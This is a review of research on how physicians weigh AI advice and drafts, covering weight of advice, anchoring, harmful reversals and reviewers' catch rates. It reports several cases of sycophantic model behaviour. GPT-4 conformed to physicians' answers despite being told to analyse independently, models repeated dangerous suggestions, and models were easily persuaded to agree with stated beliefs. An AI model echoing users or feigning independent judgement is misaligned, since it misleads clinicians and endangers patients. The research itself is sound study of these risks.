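Say a general practitioner (GP) puts a patient's risk of bowel cancer at 10%. A risk calculator gives 30%, and the GP revises the estimate to 20%. The weight of advice is (20 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.5, because the GP has moved halfway to the calculator's figure. Staying at 10% would give 0, and adopting the calculator's 30% would give 1.

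A weight of 0.5 is best if the GP and the calculator are equally accurate and make independent errors, because averaging their estimates then halves the expected squared error. The best weight on the calculator's estimate is higher if the calculator is more accurate, reaching 0.8 if the GP's squared error is on average four times the calculator's. The weight of advice therefore measures influence, and we need to know how good the advice is before we can call that influence a bias.

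The best-known medical figure for how much clinicians weigh an algorithm's advice predates the use of language models in clinics. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 British GPs to estimate the risk of colorectal cancer in 20 hypothetical patients. After each estimate, the GPs saw the risk given by QCancer, a validated statistical calculator, and could revise their own. The mean weight of advice was 0.54, meaning that the GPs moved on average about half of the way toward QCancer's estimate. This is high for this literature, since people in the earliest experiments mostly gave advice a weight of 0.2 to 0.3.

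But few of the GPs' responses were close to the mean weight of 0.54. The GPs ignored the calculator in 29% of responses, adopted its figure in full in 27%, and settled near the middle (a weight between 0.4 and 0.6) in only 12%.

The stated source of the advice may also matter. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, palliative care professionals gave more weight to a prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from another clinician. This is some evidence against the view that a colleague's mistake would do as much harm as an AI's.

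The formula breaks down in several ordinary situations. Pálfi and colleagues had to drop 7% of responses because the GP's first estimate already matched the calculator's, which puts a zero in the denominator. Another 3% fell below 0 or above 1, and they reset these to the nearest limit. Rosbach and colleagues warn that this kind of clipping can hide the true size of the effect. They used a normalized version instead, |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|), which always lies between 0 and 1. It has problems of its own, as some invented estimates show:

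| First estimate | Advice | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Normalized version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 5 | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 12 | 20 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | undefined | 0.5 |

In the second row, the person moved away from the advice, but the normalized value is small and positive, as if they had moved toward it. In the last row, the advice matched the person's first estimate, so it gave them no reason to move.

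Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then again at least two weeks later with predictions from an image-analysis AI. The normalized weight participants gave the AI's prediction averaged 0.51. A regression gave their earlier estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction 0.44, and the AI's weight was higher under time limits. Participants moved towards the AI's prediction whether it made their estimate better or worse, but they moved less when the prediction was poor.

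These numbers probably overstate the AI's influence. No group repeated the task without AI, and judging tumor cells by eye is imprecise enough that a second estimate would differ from the first even without it. The normalized measure counts any such change as reliance. Part of the regression weight could also arise without the AI's influence, because a second look at the image will often move an estimate towards the prediction of a reasonably accurate AI. The shift towards wrong predictions is harder to explain this way.

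Researchers cannot calculate the weight of advice for a clinician who sees the AI's summary before forming a view, because the measure requires a first estimate. Asking for that estimate also gives people an anchor of their own, which is why some propose it as a safeguard. Pálfi and colleagues mention this anchor as one explanation for why people usually discount advice. A weight of 0.54 among GPs who had already given an estimate might therefore understate the effect on GPs who had not.

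The formula also doesn't fit free text. There is no midpoint between a diagnosis of heart failure and one of pulmonary embolism, and a discharge summary contains dozens of statements that a physician can keep, cut or reword. A physician who deletes only one wrong drug has hardly changed the draft but may have rejected the only dangerous part.

### A trial of AI first and AI second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. It tested advice, not summaries, from GPT-4 with a custom prompt. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients.

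In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and could read its ranked diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own answers. The other 43 answered first, using resources such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. They then gave the system the case and their answers, read its response, and revised or kept their answers. The system could also produce a synthesis listing agreements and disagreements, with a critique of each diagnosis. Physicians scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

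| Condition | Cases scored | Mean overall score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians without AI | 146 | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 146 | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

The overall difference between the two orders was not significant (3.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group did 8.9 points better (confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions. The groups did about equally well at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis.

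The 75% is the AI-second physicians' score on their own first answers, not the score of a separate control group, so their later gain includes whatever they would have gained from a second look without AI. A second look alone is unlikely to explain most of the gain. Their scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These total 147, one more than the number of cases scored.) Eleven of the 12 scores that fell dropped by only one point on a four-point scale, while 29 of the 52 that rose did so by two points or more. In total, the physicians gained 102 points and lost 13.

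Anchoring could have helped the AI-first group, because anchoring on an AI that is usually right raises average accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 87 of 100 cases, and a physician working alone is right in 75, including 6 of the 13 that the AI gets wrong. A physician who copied the AI would gain 18 correct answers and lose those 6, finishing with 87. That is 12 more than the physician got alone, but the physician would no longer catch any of the AI's mistakes.

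The trial cannot show whether something like this happened. Everett and colleagues planted no errors and did not report scores separately for cases in which the AI was wrong. There is also no record of what the AI-first physicians would have answered alone, so nobody can count the correct diagnoses they gave up or never reached. The 12 falls could be counted only because the AI-second physicians had already answered, and the lack of a similar count for the other group is not evidence that AI-first is safer. In Qazi's trial, where the advice was wrong in half the cases, physicians' scores were 14 points lower.

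One AI-first physician did catch an error. The system had stated that a patient had a fever, and the physician objected that the case did not mention one. The system replied that 99.6°F was indeed not technically a fever. It is unknown how many other physicians missed similar errors.

The groups differed in more than the order. The synthesis was optional for the AI-first group but part of the standard response for the AI-second group, and the system failed to show it in about 10% of the AI-second cases. Six AI-second physicians did not always follow the instructions. More importantly, the AI-second group got advice from a model that had already received their answers.

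### When the model sees the physician's answer first

The prompt told the model to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the researcher who ran the sessions saw signs in the transcripts that it was not doing so. The team therefore compared the physicians' initial answers with the AI's supposedly independent analysis in 29 encounters from each group, matched by case.

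All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's own list in 48% of encounters when the model had seen them first, and in 3% when it had not. Complete overlap in recommended next steps was 52% and 24%, respectively. The analysis was exploratory and covered only two of the six cases, but the difference in diagnoses, about 14 encounters against 1, is too large to attribute to chance.

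A physician who lists three diagnoses and sees the AI return all three will feel more confident. In this trial, 97% of the AI-second physicians agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list. But a match is almost no evidence that the list is right if the model would have returned it even if it were wrong. On these figures, about 13 of the 14 complete matches occurred only because the model had seen the physician's answers.

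This suggests another possible reason for the 8.9-point difference. The AI-first physicians may have done better because they anchored on good advice, the AI-second physicians may have done worse because the AI's advice had already shifted towards their own answers, or both. The trial cannot separate these explanations.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how seeing an expert clinician's list of diagnoses affected AI models' own lists. They used 61 published cases and eight models, run at various reasoning settings to give 21 versions. The models' lists shared at least three diagnoses with the expert's in 65.8% of runs when the models had not seen the expert's list, and in 93.5% when they had. Seeing it also made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, although some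 of that gain was copying, since the correct diagnosis was on the expert's list.

The researchers also gave the models a misleading list without the correct diagnosis. The models then included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average, but they differed widely. GPT-4o, the model that wrote the summaries in Groningen, dropped by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting did not get worse. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the clinician's suggested steps that raters thought could be fatal, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. This may be a much smaller problem with newer models, but a hospital needs to know which model it has bought.

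Some dependence on earlier judgments is unavoidable with AI summaries because the model works from clinicians' notes. If the admitting doctor wrote "pneumonia" and three colleagues copied it into their own notes, a faithful summary will give pneumonia as the diagnosis. The next doctor could easily mistake the admitting doctor's opinion for a well-supported conclusion.

### Edited replies and specialists' notes

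Two studies of whether AI influences what physicians write appear to disagree. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), a simulation in *The Lancet Digital Health*, found that physicians' replies took on the content of AI drafts. A later trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before a consultation found no detectable change in specialists' notes.

Chen's team asked six radiation oncologists to answer messages from fictional cancer patients as they normally would. The oncologists then edited replies drafted by GPT-4 until they were clinically acceptable to send. Each oncologist handled 26 messages at both stages. Their own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited versions 160.

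Two other physicians sorted the content of the replies into ten categories. The edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts (p = 0.81) but differed significantly from the oncologists' own replies (p < 0.0001). Compared with the oncologists, GPT-4 offered more education, self-care advice and contingency plans. It was less likely to tell patients to come in or to describe what the clinician would do next. When the oncologists started from a draft, their agreement with each other also rose from 0.10 to 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

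Chen and colleagues infer that physicians may adopt the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. But some of the draft's content carries over because the task was to make each draft acceptable, and many drafts already were. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports that 58% were safe and usable without edits. An oncologist who would not have written a paragraph on self-care might see no reason to delete a good one, so the draft can change the reply without changing the oncologist's judgment.

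If an oncologist would have asked the patient to come in but sends an edited draft that doesn't, however, the patient's care changes, whether the oncologist was persuaded by the draft or just didn't notice the omission. The published comparison covers the overall mix of content, so it doesn't show how often this happened. But the oncologists judged that 7.7% of the drafts could cause severe harm or death if sent unedited, mostly because GPT-4 had misjudged or poorly conveyed how urgent the problem was.

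Physicians who start from the same draft will tend to agree whether the draft is right or wrong, so the increased agreement is not clearly an improvement either.

The chatbot trial was far larger and took place in working clinics. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, which they built on a model they identify as GPT-4.0 mini. PreA interviewed patients for about three and a half minutes and wrote a report for the specialist with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, so it combined an AI summary with AI advice. The trial randomized patients at two hospitals in western China and analyzed 2,069 of them, who saw 111 specialists. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report before the consultation.

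Tao's team tested whether the specialists were adopting the chatbot's assessments. Using 876 clinical notes, they trained a classifier to tell the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who had not. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.57 (P = 0.81). About two-thirds of the notes came from PreA patients, so a coin toss would also score about 0.57. Separate comparisons of history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment showed no significant differences. The team calls this "compelling evidence" that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

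The result makes widespread copying unlikely, along with any large change in the same direction across many patients, such as much longer histories or many more tests. But the team had deliberately shown the report on the patient's phone so that specialists could not paste it into the record.

This analysis could easily miss anchoring. If PreA's report moved one patient's diagnosis from reflux to angina and another's from angina to reflux, the notes as a group would look the same, even if both changes were wrong. For diagnoses, tests and treatments, the domain comparison used only the number in each note, so a specialist who replaced a correct diagnosis with the chatbot's wrong one would not have changed the count.

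The team also compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes on the same patients. The diagnoses substantially agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in no more than 5.7%. In the rest, the specialist had left the diagnosis blank. So when specialists wrote a diagnosis, it matched the chatbot's more than 90% of the time, by a generous definition that counted accepted alternatives. Perhaps both were usually right, or the specialists were anchoring on the chatbot's report. To find out, the team would have to run the chatbot for control patients too and hide its reports from the specialists, as Cusacovich's team did with their assistant in Spain.

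Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful or very useful for their clinical decisions, and 63 of those 72 valued its preliminary diagnostic suggestions. These ratings suggest that PreA influenced some diagnoses, although it may mainly have saved time. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the physicians had different tasks. Chen's oncologists edited the AI's text to produce the reply. In Tao's PreA trial, specialists glanced at a report, met the patient and wrote their own note. Signing a drafted discharge summary or visit note is much more like the oncologists' task, so the PreA result offers little reassurance about signing drafts. Reading a chart summary before an appointment is closer to what the specialists did, but the trial doesn't show whether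 they would have reached the same diagnosis without the report.

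## What clinicians do when the AI contradicts their own assessment

To find out whether an AI changed a clinician's mind, researchers need to know what the clinician thought beforehand. In several recent experiments, clinicians answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then keep or change their own. Nearly all of these experiments test AI advice. A physician who finds an unexpected medicine in an AI-drafted discharge summary faces a similar conflict but can usually look up the answer.

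### Four outcomes of a disagreement

Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is benign and an AI classifies it as malignant. Only one of them is right, and the dermatologist either changes the diagnosis or keeps it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Clinician's first answer | AI's answer | Clinician's final answer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Corrected mistake |
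| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful reversal |

A harmful reversal occurs when a clinician gives up a correct judgment after seeing wrong AI output. It is the clearest form of over-reliance because the clinician would have been right without the AI.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures based on these outcomes:

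relative AI reliance (RAIR) = corrected mistakes / all cases in which the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct answers kept / all cases in which the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both range from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect score. Someone who always defers to the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse.

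Measuring the AI's influence on a diagnosis requires knowing what the physician thought before seeing the AI's answer. If both diagnose pneumonia, the physician may have adopted the AI's diagnosis or reached it independently. If the physician's final diagnosis is wrong, the AI may have misled the physician or failed to correct an existing mistake.

As with the weight of advice, giving a first answer anchors clinicians to their own opinion, so the RSR probably overstates how well they resist wrong output that they see before forming one. Some of the changes will also be ordinary second thoughts, which a study without a control group can't separate from changes caused by the AI.

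### The CORA study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an AI system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. In this study, the answers came from Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own.

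The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Gains also far outnumbered losses among the physicians in Everett's trial who saw GPT-4's advice after making their own assessment.

Only 17 of the 23 overturned answers were harmful reversals. In the other six, the physician changed a correct answer that CORA had agreed with, probably because of a slip or second thoughts.

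Harmful reversals could occur only in the 48 decisions where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, and they occurred in 17 of those (35%). Across all 736 decisions the rate was 2.3%, compared with 6 to 11% in the older reviews. The overall rate is low mainly because CORA was seldom wrong.

Physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and CORA was right, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 64%. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 65%. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they adopted CORA's answer much more often when it was right than they abandoned their own when it was wrong.

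Even so, the physicians would have done better by always deferring to the AI. Across these 219 disagreements, they were right 141 times, whereas always deferring would have been right 171 times and never deferring 48 times. They lost 61 correct answers by rejecting good advice (under-reliance), more than three times the 17 they lost by giving up their own correct answers (over-reliance).

Chanda and colleagues place the physicians in the region of "appropriate reliance" because both rates were above 50%. Schemmer and colleagues set a higher standard, under which reliance is appropriate only if the human and the AI together do better than either alone. The physicians did not meet this standard, because CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions and the physicians using it did no better.

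Deferring did well because CORA was right in 78% of the disagreements, which doesn't mean clinicians should always defer. If a weaker AI had been right in only half of them, always deferring and never deferring would each have given about 110 right answers out of 219, while physicians with the same RAIR and RSR would still have had about 141. At those rates, always deferring gives the most right answers only if the AI is right in more than about 64% of disagreements, and never deferring does so only if that share is below about 36%. Physicians might behave differently with a weaker AI.

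The case for deferring to the AI also changes when the clinician has information the AI lacks. In the CORA study, the questions contained all the information the physicians had, and the researchers used only those for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. A ward doctor reading a draft about a patient they have treated all week may know much that the model was never given.

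### When a source seems to support the wrong answer

Physicians were more likely to follow CORA when they rated at least one of its citations as supporting its answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 cases if they saw such support, compared with 23 of 25 if they saw none. They also accepted good advice more often when a citation seemed to support it, in 93 of 121 cases compared with 17 of 50.

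| Citations, in the physician's view | Disagreements | Right if always deferring | Right if never deferring | Physicians right in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 144 | 121 | 23 | 101 |
| None supported it | 75 | 50 | 25 | 40 |
| All | 219 | 171 | 48 | 141 |

Chanda and colleagues worry most about the wrong answers that seemed to have support. A passage can concern the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and a physician who finds it may feel that they have checked the answer. The researchers think it helped the physicians to judge that the evidence was unsupportive.

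In the table, CORA was still right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where no citation seemed to support its answer, but the physicians' final answers were right in only 40. They kept 23 of their own correct answers but rejected 33 of CORA's correct answers. A poor citation was some evidence against CORA's answer, but the physicians gave it too much weight.

The study cannot show that the citations caused any of this. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those already leaning toward that answer may have rated them more highly. The researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. The two survival rates are also imprecise because they come from only 23 and 25 cases (confidence intervals 17 to 53% and 79 to 100%), although the difference between them is too large to be due to chance.

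### A decision about chest pain

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used a task somewhat closer than multiple-choice dermatology to deciding whether to send someone to hospital. Fifty US physicians saw an ECG and a video of an actor playing a retired patient who had become tired and short of breath after a walk and now felt fine. They answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment, and could revise each answer after advice from GPT-4. For the first two questions they read a response the researchers had prepared, and for the last two they questioned the model themselves.

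Average scores rose from 47% to 65% when the patient was a white man and from 63% to 80% when the patient was a Black woman. Much of the gain came from the triage question. At first, only 12% of the physicians chose the correct answer, full-dose aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 62% would have sent the patient for a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have waited a week.

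So these physicians were willing to change their first decision. But the trial randomized the patient's race and sex, not the advice, so it had no control group that took a second look without GPT-4. GPT-4 also had an advantage because it received a written description of the ECG as abnormal, while the physicians had to spot a subtle change on the tracing. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered, since the patient's risk category would have been the same either way. Still, learning from the AI that the ECG is abnormal gives a physician a good reason to reconsider, apart from any deference to the AI.

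The researchers did not plan to give physicians wrong advice, so the trial can't show how well they would have resisted it. But when the team repeated the prompts in May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended the stress test, the same mistake most of the physicians had made. If it had done so during the trial, it would have confirmed their error.

### When patients' results contradict the AI

In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, doctors kept trusting a false AI classification even though their own patients' results contradicted it. They treated 89% of the patients labelled "highly sensitive" to the drug and 56% of those labelled "barely sensitive". Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50.

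In the second experiment, 118 doctors tested a useless drug. 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The doctors gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was 0.

The doctors' own treatment choices limited what they could learn. A doctor in the first experiment who treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients saw only three go untreated. They could still compare treated patients across the two labels, but with about 27 in one group and 17 in the other, recovery rates can easily differ by 10 or 15 percentage points by chance, so keeping some faith in the label was understandable. The doctors' judgments in the second experiment are harder to excuse, because a typical doctor saw about 35 treated patients and 25 untreated ones recover at much the same rate.

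People tend to overrate useless treatments even without AI, especially if most patients get better anyway. The label can therefore explain the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients, but not the high ratings overall.

These doctors saw the label before they had formed any view of the patient, so the experiments don't measure harmful reversals. They are more relevant to a clinician who reads an AI summary before meeting the patient. That clinician may keep believing a wrong description despite a good deal of evidence against it. In the first experiment, doctors who thought the AI more reliable were not detectably more influenced by it, so general skepticism about AI may offer little protection.

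### Rejecting advice that was right

Relying too little on AI can be as serious a fault as relying on it too much. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. After each judgment, the dermatologists saw the opinion of an image-classification AI, which they knew was about 80% accurate, and could revise their own.

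When the dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 10%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 86%. Their final answers were right in 32% of these disagreements, barely more than the 29% they would have got right by ignoring the AI, whereas always deferring to it would have been right in 71%. Their overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, while the AI alone scored 79%.

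The scoring makes the dermatologists look somewhat more resistant to the AI's advice than they were. They rated each lesion from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and a rating near the middle counted as wrong for any lesion. A dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion after the AI gave 80 would count as rejecting the advice, despite moving more than halfway toward it. Such cases cannot have been common, because on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way toward the AI's rating (a weight of advice of about 0.1).

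Experienced clinicians may be particularly prone to keeping their own diagnosis when an AI contradicts it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and trainees in Seoul diagnosed 100 images alone, and again three months later with an image AI whose main diagnosis was right for 95. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, professors accepted the AI's in 66% of cases and senior residents in 84%. With the AI, professors' accuracy rose from 78.7% to 89.7%, but senior residents overtook them, rising from 65.0% to 93.8%. Some of the changed diagnoses will reflect clinicians' inconsistency over three months rather than the AI's influence.

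*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's esophagus (a condition that can lead to cancer), reports that examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were again more reluctant to follow the AI.

Other clinicians tend to defer to the AI. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small experiment with mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the right ones. Pálfi and colleagues found that the cancer-risk calculator's influence on British GPs did not fall much when it conflicted with their own judgment.

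It isn't clear why some people defer to the AI and others don't. The dermatologists were doing a core task of their own specialty, and their AI gave them a number without a reason, whereas CORA gave its users passages to read. Either difference might explain it, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Clinicians can also rely too little on AI summaries. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o summarize heart-failure patients' charts, with references to the source notes. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients using the full record, and half of the time they also had a summary. Their comments suggest that some disregarded the summaries entirely after noticing what they took to be minor inaccuracies.

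Physicians who threw out a summary after finding an error weren't simply being irrational, because one error is a reason to trust the rest less. But they went back to working from the record alone, which was not clearly more accurate and was probably slower. Physicians with only the record answered 88.1% of questions correctly, compared with 86.7% for those who also had a summary, and the difference was not significant. Those who used the summaries more tended to finish faster, although they may have used them more on the easier charts.

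### What a rational clinician would do

Disagreement is evidence that somebody is wrong, and how much it should worry the clinician depends on how reliable each side is. Take a yes-or-no question, and suppose that the clinician and the AI make independent errors. If the clinician is 67% sure and the AI is right in 80% of cases of this kind, the chance that the clinician is right, given that they disagree, is

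(0.67 × 0.20) / (0.67 × 0.20 + 0.33 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34

A clinician who was 95% sure would still have an 83% chance of being right after the AI disagreed. The two are equally likely to be right when the clinician's initial confidence equals the AI's accuracy.

Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, asked 61 British consultant cardiologists how sure they would need to be of a diagnosis to disregard an AI that contradicted it. The answers averaged 65 to 69%. By the calculation above, that threshold is sensible if the AI is right about two-thirds of the time, but too low if the AI is more accurate. Cardiologists with more confidence in AI tools said they would need to be surer of their own diagnosis. By the same calculation they should be, although Mahdavi and colleagues call this finding paradoxical.

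Clinicians rarely know an AI's accuracy on the kind of patient in front of them, and their own confidence may be badly calibrated. Their errors and the AI's may also be related, for example if the AI has read the clinician's notes. Schemmer and colleagues add that deciding case by case whether to follow the AI helps only if people can recognize some of its errors. If they can't tell its errors from its correct answers, the best policy is to always go with whichever is more accurate on average, the AI or the clinician.

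Clinicians can often use both assessments instead of choosing between them. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" in which the clinician and the algorithm each assign probabilities to the possible diagnoses, and the average guides what to do next. If a doctor puts heart failure at 70% and a clot in the lungs at 20%, and the AI puts them at 30% and 60%, the averages are 50% and 40%. Heart failure is still the leading diagnosis, but a 40% chance of a clot is far more than enough to justify a scan. The cardiologists in Mahdavi's survey gave similar answers, saying that if the AI contradicted them, they would order another test, go back over the data or ask a colleague.

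A survey records what people say they would do. The physicians in the experiments didn't have the survey's options and had to keep or change an answer on the spot, so the experiments are a better guide to a busy clinic than to a hospital team with time to investigate.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) lists three positions that philosophers have taken: defer to the AI, overrule it, or get a second opinion. The best-known proposal for a second opinion is in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021). Under this proposal, a physician makes a diagnosis before consulting the AI. If the AI agrees, the diagnosis stands, and if it disagrees, the physician can consult another physician. Kempt and Nagel warn against letting the AI go first, because physicians could then work backwards from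 its diagnosis to their own.

The rule would take up a lot of physicians' time. In the CORA study, at least 30% of decisions would have needed a second physician. In the heart-scan trial that Mahdavi's team analyzed, 18% of the scans on which both the cardiologist and the AI reached a verdict would have needed one.

Requiring a second opinion only when the physician and the AI disagree also treats agreement as reassurance. Jongsma and Sand object in *Agree to disagree* that physicians should have to justify a diagnosis whether or not the AI shares it. Küper's dermatology results support them. The dermatologist and the AI were both wrong in 546 of 5,352 cases, and only three of those ended with the right answer. Because the choice was between benign and malignant, the two had usually given the same wrong answer, so the rule would not have called for a second opinion in most of these cases.

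Asking patients to decide between the clinician and the AI is a poor alternative. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that patients cannot reasonably make this choice when they have no means of assessing either one.

Arguing with the AI is easier than calling a colleague, but the clinician learns much less from it. One physician in the chest-pain trial told GPT-4 that they believed a certain drug was contraindicated and asked if that was correct. A model may simply agree with a belief stated this way. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers told models that one or three physicians disagreed with their diagnosis, sometimes adding that the current guideline supported the model. As the title indicates, the models were easily persuaded. If an AI agrees with a clinician only after the clinician objects,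 the clinician should be hardly more confident than before. It is better to ask for the evidence on both sides without revealing a preference.

In a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites, Sokol recommends that clinicians be able to justify accepting or rejecting AI advice with a reason beyond the fact that the system produced it, and that they write the reason down. A written record would at least make disagreements visible afterwards. It might also help a clinician in court, since rejecting advice that turns out to be right also carries legal risk.

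### When the answer is in the record

Most of this weighing is unnecessary when the dispute is about what the record says. Suppose the GP from the earlier example remembers that the hospital stopped the patient's warfarin, but the AI summary lists it as a current medicine. The GP can open the hospital letter in less than a minute, so there is no good reason to compare their memory with the model's track record instead. They only need to decide whether the answer matters enough to spend that minute, and with a blood thinner it clearly does.

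A GP who is fairly sure the summary is wrong should still check, because memory is fallible and the hospital may have restarted the drug since. Checking protects against both accepting a wrong summary and rejecting a correct one.

Citations may also be safer here than they were in the CORA study. Deciding whether a textbook passage establishes the answer to a clinical question takes judgment, so clinicians can read it as supporting the answer they want. There is much less room for that when the source is a letter recording that the hospital stopped warfarin on 3 March. The physicians in Verma's study valued the references to source notes but disliked scrolling to the bottom of the summary to find them.

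Some factual disputes with the AI are harder to settle because the clinician has to confirm that something never happened. A single letter can prove that a patient once took warfarin, but no single document can prove that a patient has never had an allergic reaction, so checking can mean reading the whole chart. Verma and colleagues found that physicians relied on the summary alone for 83% of questions about past heart procedures, but for only 28% of questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. They suggest that it is easier to confirm a fact that a summary contains than to trust that a fact missing from the summary is also absent from the patient's history. The physicians were right to be careful, because AI summaries often omit things.

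Notes in the record can also conflict. If a stenosis is "moderate" in one note and "severe" in another, the doctor has to go back to the scan or ask the cardiologist. Doctors also make mistakes when they look things up. The physicians who had only the record got about one answer in eight wrong, compared with reference answers that two reviewers had prepared without a time limit.

None of these studies measured RAIR or RSR for facts in an AI summary, though it would not be difficult. Researchers could ask physicians to write down the medicines and main problems of patients they know, show them summaries with a few planted errors, and note whether they keep their own version, adopt the summary's, or open the patient's record.

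## How many errors clinicians catch when they review AI drafts

Clinicians reviewing an AI draft usually get no signal that there is something to resolve, as they do when AI advice contradicts their own diagnosis. A wrong dose looks just like a right one on the screen, so the reviewer has to notice it before they can weigh any evidence about it.

### Finding a fault that nothing flags

Clinicians can spot some errors, such as a misspelled drug name, by reading the draft alone, but to find invented or missing content they must remember the case or check the record. Omitted facts are the hardest to notice because the draft contains no statement to question.

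Software has the same difficulty. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI reviewers pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted fault. When the fault was something added or altered, the reviewers scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When it was a missing fact, they managed 50 to 63%, and a coin toss would give 50%. (Fox works for a company that evaluates AI systems.)

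Reviewers can sometimes detect an omission from the rest of the draft. In the intact notes that Fox's team started from, 32% of facts appeared in more than one place. If a draft leaves a finding out of the examination section, the doctor's impression further down may still refer to it, and an attentive reader could notice the mismatch. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often readers notice.

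Measuring how well people review sounds simple:

catch rate = errors the reviewer corrects / errors in the draft

The share of errors that clinicians catch depends on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, found that between 28% and 97% of sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard applied. A physician who corrects one mistake in such a note might have caught every error under the lenient standard but very few under the strict one. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in the drafts, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a tool makes in daily use.

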